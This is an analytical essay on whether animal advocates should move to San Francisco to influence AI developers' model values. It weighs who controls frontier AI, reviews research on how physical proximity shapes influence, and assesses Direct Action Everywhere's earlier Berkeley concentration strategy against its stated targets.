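OpenAI's staff and executives make ordinary decisions about what ChatGPT should say, as Anthropic's do for Claude. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has a home in San Francisco, but several of the directors who could remove him work elsewhere. The two who joined in July are David Vélez, the founder of the Brazilian digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY in New York.

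The OpenAI Foundation has so far given away little of its wealth. Its interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), and it made about $41 million in grants that year, or about $1 for every $4,000 it held. Most of the wealth is in shares rather than cash, and the Foundation may give far more in future, but a large fortune in the city does not necessarily mean a large budget for good causes.

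### London and China

Google DeepMind shows that a company can build frontier models without a head office in California. It builds Gemini from London, though many of the people working on the model are in Mountain View and the company can be overruled by its parent. An advocate in London can get to know some of the researchers, as an advocate in San Francisco can at OpenAI, and Parliament is in the same city. London may be the only place where a British advocate can live near both a frontier company and a national legislature without a visa.

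The Chinese developers are further behind, but not by much. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot AI in Beijing, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make up the model, so anyone with suitable computers can run and retrain it. The comparison leaves out the stronger models that the American companies keep to themselves, so the real gap is probably wider.

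Even a gap of six months would limit what advocates can achieve through two companies. If Claude began to discourage people from buying cheap eggs, an egg producer could build its customer service on Kimi instead, which would be about as good as Claude was a few months earlier, and retrain it to say whatever the producer liked about cages. Many businesses would stay with Claude because it is better or because switching is a nuisance. But businesses that object could leave, so a change made only to San Francisco's models would mostly affect people who don't object to it.

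### The suppliers

Anthropic's suppliers have power over how fast it can grow. The seven companies that bought shares in the private sale were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. Zinner finds that five of them already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. The new shares carry no vote on general matters, but suppliers' contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. For example, AMD's money becomes available as Anthropic installs AMD's chips.

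These rights could matter a great deal in a dispute, though there is no evidence that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. They have little to do with a model's values. Nvidia could slow a company down by sending its chips to another customer, but it has no obvious interest in Claude's views on subjects such as fish welfare.

Four of the seven, AMD, Broadcom, Google and Nvidia, have their headquarters in Silicon Valley. The case that power over AI is concentrated in the Bay Area is therefore stronger than the case that it is concentrated in San Francisco. An advocate who wanted to meet Nvidia's managers would do better to live near San Jose, an hour's drive from Weinstock's parties.

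### Washington and the towns

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a set of voluntary commitments with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration has begun using "super intelligence" to mean all AI, according to *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026). The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

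The Accord is decent evidence that Washington can make the companies act on its timetable. It is weaker evidence that Washington controls them, because they agreed voluntarily and may have expected something worse if they refused. Much will depend on who the auditors are and what the standards require. An auditor who finds a serious problem may have more influence over a release than the engineers' friends do, and an advocate with the right training could try to become an auditor. The auditors and standards are unlikely to cover the treatment of animals unless someone asks for it.

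People in places with no AI company have also begun to use the power they have. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that they sided against the data centres in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers* (Capital B, 2026). Opponents complained about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

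A town that refuses a data centre can't stop a company from training a model, because the company can build elsewhere. If enough towns refuse, computing becomes scarcer and more expensive, which slows AI development for every company. But refusing data centres doesn't let voters choose a model's values, and most of them weren't trying to. Their success should mainly encourage advocates who want AI to develop more slowly, and those advocates would have found few of the 41 campaigns in San Francisco.

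### How long the concentration may last

Someone who gives up a home and a job to live near the AI companies needs them to stay important, and to stay in San Francisco, long enough to make the move worthwhile. Office leasing is the most reassuring evidence. Anthropic has signed a 13-year lease at 300 Howard Street and will move in gradually during 2027, so it evidently expects to be in the city until about 2040. The Real Deal's *SF office leasing activity rides AI wave to near 30-year high* (2026) reports that San Francisco tenants overall leased office space in early 2026 at close to the fastest rate in 30 years.

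San Francisco has also recovered from one exodus. During the pandemic, many technology workers left for Miami and Austin, and many residents thought the city was finished. Arena Magazine attributes the workers' return partly to Stanford and Berkeley, which couldn't move with them. The episode also shows that people who can work from anywhere can leave quickly, and that people in the industry can be confident and wrong about where its future lies.

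Growth is now spreading beyond the city. In earlier booms, companies such as Google and Apple started in Silicon Valley and later opened offices in San Francisco to attract young staff. *This time, San Francisco's office boom is flowing south* (Neely, 2026) describes the reverse, with OpenAI among the companies taking large offices in the Valley. Anthropic has taken a whole building in New York. *As AI swallows San Francisco, emerging VCs find refuge* (Robbins, 2026) reports that in the same year, New York overtook the Bay Area for the first time in 20 years in the number of funds closed by new venture capital managers. This may only mean that small investors can't compete with large ones in San Francisco, but it still matters to advocates who hope to meet a variety of rich people.

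The companies' fortunes could change much faster than their locations. Fortune (2026) reports in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* that Anthropic's shares were trading near their $83 offer price on their second day and about 45% above it two weeks later. Kaufman warns that the city's recovery depends on a few firms. If customers leave Anthropic for OpenAI, the power stays in San Francisco. If they leave both for Google, much of it goes to Mountain View and London, and the advocates will have moved to the wrong place.

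The staff could also lose influence while the companies prosper. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to have AI build better AI, and he reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't do this. Engineers have influence partly because they are hard to replace. If AI takes over most of their work, executives will have less reason to listen when they object, and advocates will gain less from befriending ordinary engineers. The founders and the trustees would keep their formal powers.

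This makes Weinstock's short window more plausible, since it could close long before the leases run out. It also makes a slow strategy riskier, because the people an advocate spends three years befriending may no longer be making decisions by the end.

### What people in the city can decide

A small number of people who work in San Francisco decide which values to train into two of the three leading families of models. They also usually decide when to release those models and how to spend the money left after paying for computing. Outside directors, several of whom work in other cities or countries, can overrule them on the largest questions. A movement that wants a model to reason differently about animals has a real reason to have someone in San Francisco, provided that person can reach the few people who choose the model's values.

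The other 99% of the city's residents have hardly any control over AI, although some of them have a great deal of money. Nobody in the city can decide what Google or Moonshot builds, how many chips a supplier delivers, what Congress requires or whether a town accepts a data centre. Weinstock's claim that people in San Francisco will end factory farming if they want to is much too strong. Anthropic's staff can change what Claude tells a farmer, but they can't close his farm unless he, his customers or his government act on what it tells him.

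## Whether physical nearness changes what people think and decide

A small number of people in San Francisco choose the values of two leading families of AI models, but an advocate who moves there still has to change what some of them think. Weinstock expects advocates to do this through friendship. Nobody seems to have tested this on advocates and AI engineers, but economists and political scientists have spent decades measuring how people influence those they live, work or sit near.

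The main difficulty in studying whether nearness changes people's views is self-selection, because people usually choose whom to be near. Suppose a survey finds that engineers with vegan friends care more about chickens than other engineers do. Their friends may have persuaded them, or engineers who already cared about chickens may have been more likely to make vegan friends. The survey results would look the same either way. The best studies avoid this problem by looking at people who were brought together by something other than preference, such as alphabetical order, a waiting list or a lottery.

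### Ideas that pass between firms

Patents cite earlier patents, so they leave a rough record of who knew about whose work. *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations* (Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson, 1993) found that inventors were especially likely to cite patents from their own metropolitan area, and that this tendency faded only slowly.

Inventors in the same field often live in the same place, so they would sometimes cite their neighbours' patents even if they never spoke to them. If half the world's semiconductor inventions came from Korea, about half the citations to Korean semiconductor patents would probably come from Korea too. To allow for this, Jaffe and his co-authors paired each citing patent with one of similar date and technology that didn't cite the same earlier patent. They compared how often the patents in each group came from the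 same place as the earlier patent, and took the difference as the effect of nearness.

This method depends on how well the pairs match. Peter Thompson and Melanie Fox-Kean argued in 2005 that the technology categories were too broad. When they used narrower ones, the effects of being in the same city or state disappeared and only the effect of being in the same country remained, according to AcaWiki's *Patent citations and the geography of knowledge spillovers*. Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2019) repeated the test on a much larger scale in *Knowledge spillovers and patent citations*, using patents granted in 1976, 1986, 1996 and 2006. Under the strictest matching, the effect within the United States again disappeared for 1976, but it remained and grew in the later years, and California was one of the states that contributed to the increase. Distance seems to have mattered more to inventors as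 communication became cheaper, contrary to what many people expected.

Physical nearness can have a large effect where many laboratories are close together. *Localized Knowledge Spillovers* reports that, among groups of research laboratories in the north-eastern United States, patent citations were four to six times more likely to come from the same group than matched patents would predict.

Patents can't show how an idea travelled. An inventor might hear of another firm's idea from a friend, from a new colleague who used to work there, or from someone who has invested in both firms. *The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions* (Atkin, Chen and Popov, 2022) tried to isolate in-person meetings. The researchers used phone locations from 2016 and 2017 to identify about 51,500 people working for patenting firms within 50 miles of Stanford, an area that includes San Francisco. They counted a meeting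 whenever people from two different buildings each spent at least ten minutes in the same city block during the same half-hour.

Firms whose staff met more often also cited each other more, but this could be because people arrange meetings with those they want to learn from. The researchers therefore looked at how often people who worked next door to firm A crossed paths with people who worked next door to firm B. If they did so often, the local roads, cafés and housing probably brought the staff of A and B together as well. To rule out meetings about shared business, the researchers used only neighbours whose industries neither cited nor supplied each other. They also left out the neighbours' meetings within five kilometres of A or B, in case the firms had chosen their locations with such meetings in mind.

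On this basis, they estimated that removing a quarter of face-to-face meetings in Silicon Valley would reduce citations between firms by about 8%. They got much the same estimate whether they used neighbours' meetings during the working day or at other times, and took this as a sign that chance encounters were responsible.

The Silicon Valley study gives Weinstock the most support, because it suggests that useful encounters happen all over a region and not just inside an office. But people whose phones are in the same block may never speak. The data also come from before the pandemic, and the researchers calculated that meetings would fall by 17% and citations by about 5% if a quarter of office workers stayed at home.

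*Physical co-presence of workers is linked with the evolution of interfirm networks* (2026) found that firms whose workers spent time in the same places were more likely to form new ties, but only if the firms were in different industries. This might encourage animal advocates, whose work has little in common with an AI engineer's. However, the finding is only an association, and firms with a reason to work together could also have had a reason to be in the same places.

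All of these studies measure whether people learn about something useful to them. An engineer who cites a neighbour's patent already wanted to build a better chip, but an advocate has to change what the engineer wants, and citations don't measure that kind of change.

### Inside one building

A more precise test comes from one of the largest technology co-working buildings in the United States. Its managers gave offices to start-ups from a waiting list as rooms became free, so the start-ups had little say in who their neighbours were. In *Proximate (Co-)Working*, Roche, Oettl and Catalini (2023) followed 251 of these start-ups for 30 months and recorded which web tools each one used, such as error-tracking software, to see whether a start-up would adopt a tool that a neighbour already had.

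Start-ups within 20 metres of each other, or about two offices apart, were 2.5 percentage points more likely to do so. Beyond 20 metres, start-ups on the same floor had no more influence on each other than start-ups on different floors. The effect reached further, to about 30 metres, only when the route between two offices passed through a common area such as a kitchen.

The building also held a Friday lunch for about 250 people and recorded who came. Near neighbours were more likely to attend the same lunches. Start-ups copied each other most when they went to lunch together but were otherwise dissimilar. Roche and colleagues think that similar firms can learn from each other without being near each other, while dissimilar ones need more help to start talking.

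This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that putting animal advocates and AI engineers in one building would have some effect, but concern for animals may spread less easily than software. A start-up gives up little by adopting a tool for tracking errors, and both firms want their websites to work. An engineer who adopts her neighbour's concern for hens may have to argue with her manager about it.

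People who share a building may also ignore each other. *Space and Structure* describes a company that moved its headquarters and assigned desks almost at random. Sitting nearby increased contact more within units than between them. Employees who sat near a supervisor had less contact with other units, perhaps because they wanted to look busy with their own unit's work. If the same is true at Mox, animal advocates there will mostly get to know other animal advocates, and a visiting engineer will talk less if her boss is in the room.

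### Working with colleagues

Several studies of people who already work together bear on whether a movement's members should live in one place. Lin, Frey and Wu (2022), in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, analysed 20 million research papers and 4 million patent applications. They called a paper disruptive if later researchers tended to cite it without citing the earlier work it drew on. The chance that a paper was disruptive fell from 28% to 22% as the distance between its authors rose from zero to more than 600 kilometres.

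The study also indicates how much self-selection can exaggerate an effect. The gap shrank from six percentage points to less than one when the researchers compared papers by the same author and adjusted for field, period, team size and several other differences. In that comparison, the chance fell only from 20.4% to 19.5%. Scientists still chose when to collaborate at a distance, so distance may not explain all of even this smaller gap.

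Distance changed what people did in these teams more than it changed the results. In a sample of papers that stated who had done what, the same scientists helped to conceive the research 63% of the time when their co-authors were in the same city and 51% when they weren't. Distance was especially bad for junior people. Two authors were much less likely to have planned the research together if one was far better known than the other, but only in remote teams; in local teams, the gap in fame hardly mattered.

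*The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2025) gives stronger evidence that junior staff benefit from sitting near their teammates. It follows software engineers at a large American company from 2019 to 2024. Some teams had sat together before the pandemic, while others had been spread out and so lost less contact when the offices closed in 2020. The paper compares how much each group changed after the closure, and makes a similar comparison for when the company called people back. Sitting near teammates increased the feedback engineers received on their code by 18.3% and improved the quality of the code. Most of the gains went to newer and younger staff.

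These results suggest that an advocacy movement should put beginners in the same room as experienced people, in whatever city. They also suggest that the leaders Weinstock wants to move would gain less from a hub than the young people around them, who would nevertheless need the leaders there.

### How legislators' neighbours affect their votes

Parliaments are useful for studying influence because they publish where members sit and how they vote. Members of the European Parliament sit with their political group, and most of the larger groups seat ordinary members in alphabetical order. *Peer Effects in Legislative Voting* (Harmon, Fisman and Kamenica, 2018) uses this rule to compare members who sat together because of their surnames with other pairs from the same group. It covers more than three million votes between 2006 and 2010.

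Two members of the same group voted differently about 8.6% of the time. Sitting side by side reduced this by 0.6 percentage points, to about 8%. The effect was about a tenth as large as that of coming from the same country. It was larger for two women and for two people from the same country. It was also larger in close votes, reaching nearly two percentage points when the margin was 1% or less.

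People with similar surnames may have similar backgrounds, so the researchers controlled for how close the names were. They also checked party leaders and members of smaller groups, who don't sit alphabetically. Neighbouring surnames made no difference to how they voted, which suggests that the effect among other members came from where they sat.

The influence also lasted. The Parliament meets in both Brussels and Strasbourg, with different seating plans, so some members are neighbours in one city but not the other. Members who had sat together in Strasbourg went on to agree more in Brussels even when they sat apart, so they weren't simply copying their neighbour's vote.

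However, Harmon and colleagues measured agreement, and so couldn't tell who had moved towards whom. The study therefore can't settle the worry about capture.

A later study comes closer to testing whether someone with a cause can influence the person in the next seat. In *Reverse Revolving Doors*, Alquézar-Yus and Amer-Mestre (2024) identified members of the European Parliament who had once worked for an interest group, from small charities to lobbying firms. They made up 28% of members between 2004 and 2019. When a vote concerned the group's subject, members who sat beside its former employee were 2.4% more likely to vote the same way than those who sat beside an average member. They were also less likely to abstain. On other subjects, the former employees had no extra influence.

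This pattern makes it more likely that the former employees influenced their neighbours and not the reverse, since a generally charming neighbour would have had an effect on every subject. The influence came from people who had worked for groups with little money to spend on lobbying, like most of the animal movement. But their neighbours soon stopped voting with them. The former employees and their neighbours were also fellow legislators, elected on the same terms. The equivalent animal advocate would be an engineer at Anthropic who sits beside the people who write Claude's guidance, not a campaigner who lives across town.

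US Senator Robert Menendez once told colleagues that Kirsten Gillibrand, who sat beside him, kept grabbing him to ask whether he could talk to particular senators about her bill on health care for people who responded to the September 11 attacks. *Roll-call voting under random seating assignment*, by Darmofal, Finocchiaro and Indridason, quotes his story before presenting evidence that influence between seatmates may be unusual.

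Researchers studied Iceland's parliament, where ordinary members draw numbered balls from a box for their seats. This allows a cleaner experiment than alphabetical seating, because chance alone decides who sits together. They tested whether neighbours voted alike in 23 sessions between 1995 and 2015, using several measures of voting and several definitions of a neighbour. Of 414 tests, 370 found no statistically significant effect.

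The other 44 are about twice as many as expected by chance, but the tests overlap so much that this is hard to interpret. Icelandic parties also keep strict discipline, which leaves little for a neighbour to change. Another researcher analysed the same seating lottery with a different method and got quite different results. The study is therefore a reason to expect small effects, but it doesn't show that there are none.

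Results from offices are no more encouraging. New members of the US House of Representatives choose their offices in an order set by lottery, and a 2012 study found that having offices near each other had no effect on how they voted or which bills they supported. But Harmon and colleagues point out that the study's estimates were too imprecise to rule out even a large effect.

### Changing minds and joining movements

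Research on how legislators vote is not very relevant to whether an engineer cares about chickens. Research on students is more relevant, and students often don't choose whom they live near, because many universities assign rooms at random. Reviewing this research, Darmofal and colleagues report that the people students happened to live near affected their grades, their later jobs, their racial attitudes and whether they joined fraternities and similar groups. So living with someone can change a person's values as well as her habits. But students are young, and many arrive without friends. Some of Anthropic's newer staff may be in a similar position, though a 40-year-old engineer with two children probably isn't.

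Before a 1998 election, the political scientists Alan Gerber and Donald Green tested whether contacting voters in person raised turnout more than other methods. They randomly assigned about 30,000 registered voters in New Haven, Connecticut, to receive visits, phone calls, letters or nothing. Visits raised turnout substantially, letters raised it slightly, and phone calls had no effect. Later experiments found that unhurried calls from volunteers could also raise turnout, so part of the advantage of a visit may come from having a proper conversation.

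Getting people to vote is easier than giving them a new moral concern. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested something closer to the latter in a Miami experiment published in 2016. Canvassers knocked on doors and talked for about ten minutes, either about prejudice against transgender people or about recycling. Voters who talked about prejudice were still more accepting of transgender people three months later. In later experiments on attitudes to immigrants, canvassers had a lasting effect when they gave arguments and also exchanged personal stories without judging the voter, but no effect when they only gave arguments.

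These experiments are good evidence for talking to people face to face, and they suggest that advocates should argue less and listen more. They give advocates little reason to move to San Francisco, because the canvassers were strangers who visited once, and an advocate could have many ten-minute conversations on a two-week trip. A friend may well achieve more than a stranger, but these experiments didn't test that.

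Personal ties seem to matter more when people already agree with a cause and must decide whether to act. The sociologist Doug McAdam studied applicants to Freedom Summer, a dangerous 1964 campaign to register black voters in Mississippi. He compared more than 700 who went with about 240 who were accepted but withdrew. Nearly everyone in both groups believed in the cause, but those who went had more close friends among the other volunteers, belonged to more political organisations and had more experience of activism.

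To limit self-selection, McAdam compared people who had all applied, which is much better than comparing volunteers with the general public. This doesn't rule out self-selection, because the most determined applicants may also have made more friends among activists. If he was right about friendship, an engineer at an AI company who privately worries about factory farming may be more likely to speak up when two colleagues on her team do so with her. The ties that matter would then be between employees, and an advocate could help most by introducing them to each other.

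### What carries over to San Francisco

The studies differ in how close people were and in what they had in common, which affects how useful each one is to an advocate choosing where to live:

| Study | How close people were | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Atkin and colleagues | In the same city block for ten minutes | Nearness to targets, if they already want the information |
| Roche and colleagues | Offices within 20 metres | Clustering of allies; nearness to targets only in a shared building |
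| Lin and colleagues | The same city | Clustering of allies, slightly |
| Emanuel and colleagues | Near teammates in an office | Clustering of allies, mainly for beginners |
| Harmon and colleagues | Adjacent seats | Clustering of allies, since members belonged to the same group |
| Alquézar-Yus and Amer-Mestre | Adjacent seats | Nearness to targets, for advocates who become their colleagues |
| Darmofal and colleagues | Adjacent seats, or seats in the next row | Neither |

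There is better evidence for working near allies than for living near the people advocates want to influence. The evidence on allies applies almost unchanged to advocates, who, like the people studied, have shared goals and beginners to train. But it is evidence for sharing an office, which they can do in most cities.

Living in the same city as AI engineers is a very weak form of nearness by comparison. In the co-working building, influence between neighbours disappeared after 20 metres. An advocate at Mox may be more than a mile, or 80 times that distance, from the people she hopes to influence. Only the research on patents, papers and phone locations finds effects across a whole city or region, and it concerns technical knowledge that the recipients could use in their work.

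Weinstock could reply that an advocate can't get within 20 metres of an engineer by staying in Australia. This is true, and it is probably the strongest argument he can draw from the evidence. An advocate who lives in the city can take a room in a house full of engineers, rent a desk beside them or apply for a job on their team. If she does none of these things, the research gives little reason to expect that living there will help her. She would do better to find the house or the job first and move to the city because of it.

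Even when they sat next to each other, European legislators changed their votes on only a handful of questions in a thousand. An effect that small could still matter a lot when a few people make a close decision that affects millions of users, as may happen when a team writes guidance for a model. It would matter very little if the advocate's friend at the company has a job unrelated to such decisions, such as billing.

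### Testing it on advocates and AI staff

A direct test would not be very hard to design. Sentient Futures could start with its residency. If more qualified people apply than it can house, it could choose residents by lottery and offer the others the same money and training where they already live. A year later, it could compare what the two groups had achieved, including how many AI staff they knew and whether any of those staff had done something for animals as a result.

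The same lottery could test for capture. An outside researcher could ask both groups to assess the AI companies anonymously before and after the residency. If the residents' assessments became more favorable and the others' didn't, living in San Francisco would be the likely reason. Also collecting assessments under their own names, and comparing them with the anonymous ones, would show whether residents had changed their minds or had only become more careful about what they said.

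A second experiment could test the effect on engineers. Organisers would invite AI staff to a series of dinners and randomly seat each person with either an animal advocate or someone who talks about an unrelated subject, such as housing. A third group could have the same conversations by video. Asking participants afterwards whether they care about animals would be unreliable, because people like to please their hosts. It would be better for someone unconnected with the dinners to contact participants three months later, give each of them $50 to divide among several charities, and ask them to grade a set of AI answers, including a few about farming.

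Engineers talk to each other, so a guest from the animal table might persuade a colleague from the housing table, which would hide the effect. Assigning whole teams to the same kind of table would reduce this problem but require more people.

To detect a change equal to a fifth of the usual spread in people's answers, researchers would need about 400 guests at each of two kinds of table. For a change half that size, they would need about 1,600 at each, or 3,200 in all, which is 60% of Anthropic's staff. Mox has trouble getting company employees to come in the evening, so researchers would probably detect only a fairly large effect.

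No experiment with dinners could show whether they led a company to change its models, because there are only a few frontier AI companies and nobody can assign friends to them at random. For evidence of that effect, advocates have to rely on case histories, where self-selection is much harder to rule out.

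## What happened when animal activists concentrated in Berkeley

Animal activists have already tried gathering in the Bay Area city of Berkeley. In August 2015, nearly eleven years before Weinstock's essay, Wayne Hsiung asked activists to move there. Hsiung was a founder of Direct Action Everywhere (DxE), a network whose members disrupt shops and restaurants and openly remove animals from farms. A year later he published a plan with dates, so readers can now check how much of it came true.

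### Why one city

Hsiung took his model from Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 protests against inequality. In *Should I Move... for the Animals?* (2015), he points out that Adbusters, the magazine behind the protests, asked people to come to Wall Street rather than occupy their local banks. Within weeks, there were camps in dozens of other cities. He thought animal activists were doing the opposite by spreading out and even seeking places with little sympathy for animals.

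The Occupy example suits San Francisco better than Berkeley. The protesters went to the financial district because bankers worked there, whereas hardly anyone in Berkeley raises animals for food. Hsiung also credits the protests with policy changes such as longer unemployment benefits, but he doesn't show that the protests caused them.

Hsiung's reasons for concentrating were shared resources, growth and political opportunity. One large group can rent a single meeting place instead of the ten that ten scattered groups would need. People who see each other regularly also find it easier to ask for help, so fewer of them leave the work to others. He thought commitment was perhaps the most important thing activists could share, citing McAdam, the sociologist who had studied the Freedom Summer volunteers.

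An obvious objection to the growth argument was that other cities would lose their best organisers. Hsiung replied that DxE's chapters in Vancouver and Chicago had done well after organisers left, because new people took over. He also expected a successful hub to inspire activists elsewhere. Two chapters are not much evidence, and losing one or two organisers is very different from losing most of a group.

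Hsiung considered political opportunity perhaps the most important reason. If every animal activist in the world moved to Berkeley, he argued, they could get the city to ban the killing of animals. They could then use the city as a base for change elsewhere, much as Britain helped to stop the slave trade abroad after campaigners had won at home. This argument depends on the choice of city far more than the others do, because a few hundred activists can win a vote only in a place that is small and already sympathetic.

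### The roadmap

Hsiung (2016), in *The Roadmap to Animal Liberation*, predicted that within ten years Berkeley would pass a bill of rights for animals and make veganism its legal and moral baseline. Supporters would flock to the city, and activists would then take their methods and people elsewhere until the last slaughterhouse on Earth closed in about 40 years. The full plan also set national goals, according to LADbible's *Vegan Manifesto Reveals Activists Want A Constitutional Bill Of Animal Rights*: DxE wanted a ban on meat sales by 2035, legal personhood for animals by 2045 and a constitutional bill of rights by 2055.

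Hsiung had some grounds for optimism. DxE members were joining city commissions, and a council member had taken part in one of the group's disruptions. *The Animal Rights Movement Comes of Age* (Groff 2016) describes an encouraging few months in which activists opened an animal rights centre in Berkeley and 100 people joined a spontaneous march. In the same months, the city council condemned dog meat as animal abuse (Groff 2016), though this required almost nobody in Berkeley to change what they ate.

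The ten years ended on 7 September 2026. Berkeley has no bill of rights for animals, and its residents can still buy meat, eggs and leather. The city does ban fur sales and the operation of factory farms. Many of its other animal rules are ordinary. The City of Berkeley's *Chapter 10.04 Dog and Cat Licenses and Regulations* covers topics including licences, loose dogs and feral cats, and still refers to an animal's owner or guardian.

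DxE also set some less ambitious targets. *Some Big Updates to DxE's Roadmap for Change* (Bernier, 2021) compares the 2016 plan with the results five years later. In 2021, DxE revised the plan to focus on California as a whole rather than Berkeley, and *DxE’s Roadmap to an Animal Bill of Rights* (Direct Action Everywhere, 2016) includes the new targets for 2025.

| Target | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
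| 300 active participants in the Bay Area | 2020 | Never more than 200 by mid-2021 |
| A city with many DxE activists bans fur or another animal product | 2025 | Berkeley did so in 2017 and San Francisco in 2018 |
| California stops the building and expansion of factory farms | 2025 | It has not |
| Several Californian cities stop buying animal products | 2025 | Berkeley resolved only to halve its spending on them |
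| Berkeley passes a bill of rights for animals and makes veganism the legal baseline | September 2026 | It has done neither |

### The fur bans

DxE's clearest success was an early one, a ban on fur sales that cost Berkeley very little. When the council took it up in March 2017, Berkeleyside (2017) reported that nobody from the public spoke against it. The council member who proposed the ban wrote that "virtually no Berkeley businesses" were involved in the fur trade. One supporter told the council she had moved to Berkeley for its culture of compassion, which is at least a sign that the city was attracting sympathetic people.

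The council weakened the ban before passing it. Sophie Hahn, another member, won an exemption for cowhide and sheepskin, arguing partly that people already raise those animals for meat. Three members voted against her version because they wanted a stricter ban. The council was far from making veganism the legal baseline, since it treated the killing of cows and sheep as a reason to allow the sale of their skins.

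It is also unclear how much credit DxE deserves. Pallotta's *Berkeley, California, Becomes Second U.S. City to Ban Sale of Fur Clothing* reports that another local group, Berkeley Coalition for Animals, led the campaign and that the city modelled its law on West Hollywood's. West Hollywood passed its ban in 2011, two years before DxE existed, despite having a luxury fashion trade that stood to lose business. A city could therefore ban fur without activists moving there from around the world.

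In *Making Fur History in Berkeley*, a post on DxE's blog, King (2017) attributed the movement's progress largely to its growing community, whose efforts had gone "mostly unchallenged". The lack of opposition probably mattered at least as much as the community's growth.

San Francisco was a harder test because some of its shops sold fur. At a hearing covered in SFBay's *Katy Tang floats San Francisco fur ban*, the owner of a leather shop said he would lose 10% of his sales. Tang, the supervisor sponsoring the ban, said Berkeley's law had inspired hers. According to VegNews, a local group called Compassionate Bay had proposed the ordinance. The supervisors passed it unanimously in March 2018 (Pallotta, *San Francisco Becomes First Major U.S. City to Ban Fur*). Tang's remark is good evidence that success in Berkeley helped produce success elsewhere, though San Francisco is a similar city only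 a few miles away.

The hub had less to do with the statewide ban. The legislator behind it, Laura Friedman, represented Glendale, near Los Angeles, which had its own fur ban. Her office's *Friedman Introduces Bill to Ban the Sale of Fur in California* (2018) lists the sponsors as the Humane Society of the United States, a large national charity, and two groups called Animal Hope and Wellness Foundation and Animal Hope in Legislation. But DxE was also among the groups that pushed for the law, according to Duane Morris' *Will California Be the First to Ban Fur Sales Statewide?*

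The governor signed the bill in October 2019, and it took effect in January 2023. According to the Office of Assemblymember Laura Friedman (2019), the law exempts leather, cowhide, shearling, used fur, and fur for religious purposes, among other things. World Animal News' *Berkeley Becomes The First U.S. City To Go 50% Plant-Based By 2024* reports that DxE credits its own advocacy for all three bans. DxE deserves some credit, particularly in the Bay Area, but the state might well have banned fur without it.

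### Two hundred people

Hsiung's prediction that supporters would flock to Berkeley did not come true on the scale he wanted. Using a database of who took part in its actions, DxE never counted more than 200 active participants in the Bay Area in the years before its 2021 review. DxE did not report how many of them had moved there for the cause, and some were presumably locals who would have become activists anyway.

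Bernier admits that DxE was behind on growth, but he concludes that rapid growth might not be necessary, since a small number of trained activists had helped win the fur bans. In the same update, DxE moved the date for its final goal, a constitutional bill of rights for animals, from 2055 to 2040, citing its progress and the public alarm over climate change and COVID-19. The earlier date is odd, given that DxE had missed its recruitment target by a third. But Bernier has a point about small numbers, because 200 people, only a tenth of the animal movement by Weinstock's count, did get some laws passed.

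They could do this because many other residents agreed with them. In 2020 Hsiung ran for mayor of Berkeley against the incumbent, Jesse Arreguín. League of Women Voters' *The November 2020 Election* gives Hsiung 24.09% of the vote and Arreguín 62.55%. *Initiative Petition* (Williams-Ridley, 2023) puts the total vote for mayor at 57,885, so Hsiung received about 14,000 votes, or 70 for every active DxE participant. Some of these voters may only have wanted a different mayor, but the result suggests that DxE's strength in Berkeley came more from people who already lived there than from the activists who moved there.

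### The city's own food

Concentration seems to have mattered most in DxE's campaign over Berkeley's food purchasing. In March 2021 the city adopted a policy to replace half of its animal-based food purchases within four years, according to Sentient's *How One Small City in California Is Going Plant-Based* (2021). In July the council went a little further and resolved to halve its spending on animal products by 2024. KQED's *Citing Climate Change, Berkeley to Offer Vegan Meals at Public Events, Buildings* reports that DxE had wanted the city to serve only plant-based food and protested every week outside City Hall and the mayor's home. DxE's lead organiser, Almira Tanner, said the group used the last two days before the vote to get the 100% plant-based target into the resolution, where it became an "eventual goal".

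This campaign needed activists who lived nearby, because few people would fly to Berkeley every week to stand outside the mayor's house. Surge's *Berkeley becomes the first US city to commit to a plant-based future* describes a 16-month effort that included Hsiung's run for mayor. Arreguín, who had beaten Hsiung, helped write the resolution.

But Berkeley might have done something similar without the protests. It presented the resolution mainly as a way to cut greenhouse gases, and it had already become the first American city to ban gas lines in new buildings. San Francisco had partly shifted to plant-based food the year before. When activists choose a city because it tends to adopt new policies first, it is hard to tell how much they contributed to the policies it then adopts.

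The resolution also left out schools, which a separate district runs, and Berkeley does not seem to have published figures showing whether it met the 2024 target. New York City has published its results, and Green Queen's *New York City Ups Spending on Plant-Based Food* reports that the city bought 15% less animal protein in 2025 than in 2019, including 67% less beef and other ruminant meat. New York has many animal advocates of its own, so the comparison isn't evidence against hubs in general, but it does mean that being the first city to pass a resolution is a poor measure of how many animals the resolution spares.

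### Two votes on factory farms

On 5 November 2024, voters in two parts of the Bay Area decided whether to ban factory farms. Measure DD applied to Berkeley, and Measure J applied to most of Sonoma County, a farming area about an hour's drive north. Both defined factory farms using the federal definition of a concentrated animal feeding operation, which depends on the number of animals confined and, for smaller farms, on pollution.

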